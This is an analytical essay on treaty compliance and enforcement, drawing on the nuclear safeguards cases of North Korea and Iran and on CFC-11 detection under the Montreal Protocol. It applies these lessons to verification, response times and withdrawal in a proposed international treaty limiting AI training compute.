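Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They compared treaties to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its few mistakes do not show that rehearsals are useless. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

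They illustrated this with a model of two countries that both charge 100% tariffs. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. If each responds to cheating by restoring high tariffs for two periods, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% will hold. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even a threat never to cooperate again can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need more enforcement.

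Neither side can settle this with compliance rates. Chayes and Chayes conceded that nobody can measure how well states obey treaties in general, and Downs and colleagues accepted that strongly enforced agreements are too rare for a proper comparison. Both sides do, however, discuss the treaties on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, treaties limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged many times the limit. In 1978 governments instead agreed to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes stressed that the tanks were easy to check, while Downs and colleagues stressed that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Both features probably mattered, since ports can only detain ships for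 faults that their inspectors can find.

Chayes and Chayes also claimed, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, that a high chance of discovery deters violations "regardless of the prospect of sanctions" because it lowers their expected benefit. In the deterrence formula, discovery would then reduce the gain (G) even if the chance of a sanction (q) were zero.

Detection alone can reduce the gain from cheating when that gain depends on secrecy. A secret missile programme is worth less once a rival has seen it and started building its own, but a smuggled server runs just as well whether or not Washington knows where it is. A secret project to train a powerful AI model falls in between. Rivals who discovered it might speed up their own work, which would reduce the cheat's lead but also defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to slow everyone down.

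### How North Korea left

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known case of monitoring by a body that can't punish. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors count and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. If they find a problem, the agency's 35-country board can vote to report the state to the UN Security Council. The board can also suspend technical aid, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto those sanctions.

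Detection worked well in North Korea. Inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. Chayes and Chayes's article, published that spring, cited North Korea as a country that had yielded to pressure and accepted inspection.

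The board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, which supports the case for management. But in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993.

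The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear bomb and more than 13 years after the IAEA's board first reported it to the Council. North Korea has since tested five more bombs, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Better instruments would have made little difference, because the agency knew within months that North Korea's declaration was false. Governments had strong reasons not to put much pressure on the country. China didn't want it to collapse, and Seoul was within range of its artillery.

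### Iran after the air strikes

The UN Security Council acted faster the first time the IAEA board reported Iran, in 2006. It ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when Iran refused. Russia and China voted for the first sanctions, ten months after the report. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Council suspended the sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal and that they returned in 2025, after talks to restore the deal failed.

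On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Planning for such an attack must have started long before the vote, so the finding can't have been its main cause. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's chronology, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, records an agreement to restart inspections in September 2025, which Iran cancelled in November. A second war began in February 2026.

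The board did not report Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The two countries were also opposing a push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). In a letter of 2 December, Iran maintained that the Council no longer had any legal basis even to discuss the 2015 resolution (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

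Meanwhile the IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is at one site but can't verify this. Inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since February 2026 they have worked only at the Bushehr power plant, which the United States and three European governments have complained about, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

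The agency's report of 13 November said it could not conclude that "there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. That doesn't mean Iran is building a bomb. As in the June draft of the Chip Security Act, being unable to rule out diversion is enough for an adverse finding. The nuclear system therefore has a settled way of interpreting missing information, which chip monitoring still lacks, but it has no agreed response.

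Iran did suffer a very heavy consequence, but it came from two governments acting outside the treaty, and it ended most of the monitoring. Iran accuses them of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Whether or not that is true, a government that expects more bombing has a strong reason to hide which sites and how much uranium survived. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

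### Banned gas over eastern China

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging case, in which nobody needed permission to collect the evidence because it came from the air. The treaty gave developing countries, including China, until 2010 to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but the leaks should shrink every year.

In *Nature* in May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and suspected new production in eastern Asia. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012,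 mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Too few stations covered the rest of the world to show where the remainder came from.

Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that the world emitted about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about 18,000 fewer than in 2018 and close to the level before the rise. A companion study found a large drop in eastern China.

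Several things could have contributed to this. First, the scientists showed that someone was cheating, and in July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using the gas. Because the companies were breaking Chinese law, the Chinese government could act against them without admitting that it had itself broken the treaty. It inspected foam factories across the country, closed illegal production sites and tightened supervision of the plants that make the main raw material. A court in Zhejiang later jailed the head of a foam company.

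The treaty's funding and trade rules were in place throughout the cheating, so they can't explain why the cheating declined when it did. The fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, and the trade rules bar members from trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. These provisions probably explain much of why China had joined, had a ban to enforce and cared about its standing with the other members. Those members could also have threatened to withhold the money China was still receiving to phase out other chemicals, but they never formally declared it in breach.

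Outside detection most likely prompted the government to enforce its own law. The timing fits, though nobody can say how much of the fall came from arrests and how much from companies that stopped when they saw inspectors coming. Detection also took years, since the rise began around 2013. Foam makers risked closure and prison, so this was not a case of monitoring without penalties.

Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol was very deep, since most of the early cuts came before countries ratified it. The CFC-11 case doesn't really refute them, because cheap foam mattered to a few factories in Shandong but very little to the Chinese state. Smuggled AI chips are worth a lot to the state, so a report of 72 chips in Shanghai is unlikely to bring the same response. Malaysia, which has its own export permits, is a closer match, and the kind of help Chayes and Chayes describe, such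 as paying for a registry and training inspectors, might do some good there.

### Two proposals for AI computing

Nobody has agreed a treaty on AI computing, but researchers have worked out parts of what one would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but does not deal with punishment. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

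The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. Devices on the network cables could record some of the traffic between chips. Sensors could measure electricity use to check whether a data centre does more computing than it declares. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen slices of a declared job on a computer they trust and compare the results. If 5% of the slices were false, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one about 95% of the time. These checks only work if inspectors know about the data centre. Finding hidden ones depends on methods such as satellite images and purchase records. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against people trying to cheat.

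The proposal does not specify who would judge a breach or what would follow, leaving both to a future treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to specify both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and bans research that brings such AI closer.

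The draft would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and would require reports on runs above 10²². Members would have to put any cluster larger than about 16 H100s into monitored facilities. An international technical body would do the monitoring under a council of member governments. Members could begin with trade restrictions and other sanctions against a suspected violator. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. They could do this to countries outside the agreement too.

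### How long a response can take

The IAEA tries to time its inspections according to how quickly missing material could be made into a weapon. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if the material needs much more processing. For AI, the comparable time is the length of a training run, which depends on how many chips the violator has. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

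| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in the ten months that the Council took to sanction Iran in 2006. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish about 15 such runs in the 15 months between the finding and the report in 2025 and 2026. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it onto a disk, so destroying the chips does not remove it.

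A treaty could prohibit a step that comes before training. Under the draft, a state would be in violation once it kept 1,000 chips outside the monitored facilities. Collecting the chips, building a site and connecting its power would probably take months, which gives inspectors something to find. Members could also agree on the first response in advance, such as automatically stopping chip deliveries to a state that blocks an inspection for ten days. The Surat pollution market similarly charged factories for missing readings. Chip licences that expire unless renewed would work faster still, if both sides trusted whoever renewed them.

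### Objections to a compute treaty

A treaty like this would be about as deep as treaties get, because it would require the two leading AI powers to give up something that both consider vital to their economies and armed forces. Downs and colleagues' argument implies that it would need very strong enforcement, but the countries best able to enforce it are also the ones most tempted to cheat. If the United States or China violated it, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders just when it needed both. The Security Council has the same weakness. According to the draft itself, the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

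The threat of military attack may also be too severe to be credible. New Zealand's officials hesitated even to put fishermen's boats at risk. A president deciding whether to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would have much stronger reasons to hesitate, and would want to be almost certain of the evidence. The draft does provide for milder steps first, but a violator that expected members to stop there might accept the sanctions and keep violating the treaty.

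Iran's experience raises another problem, because a register that helps inspectors find every large cluster would also help air forces target them. Governments would be more willing to supply this information if the treaty protected declared sites from attack, but that protection would be hard to reconcile with a clause that permits attacks. China and the United States would also worry about spying, because a device that checks what a cluster is doing could reveal how its owner builds models.

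Chayes and Chayes's concerns apply here too. The line between forbidden AI research and ordinary computer science would be hard to draw, and members would disagree in good faith about which projects were allowed. Limits on computing would need regular revision, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. If the number needed halved each year, then five years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. Any treaty would need a forum for settling such questions, and sanctions would be a poor substitute.

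Finally, a state could leave the treaty, as North Korea left the NPT after receiving years of fuel oil. The NPT requires three months' notice, long enough for 10,000 chips to perform 10²⁴ operations about 30 times. A compute treaty could discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to shut down or return the chips it had obtained as a member. But inspectors can't remove 10,000 chips from a country that refuses to give them up, so this requirement would be much more effective if the chips stopped working when the state left.
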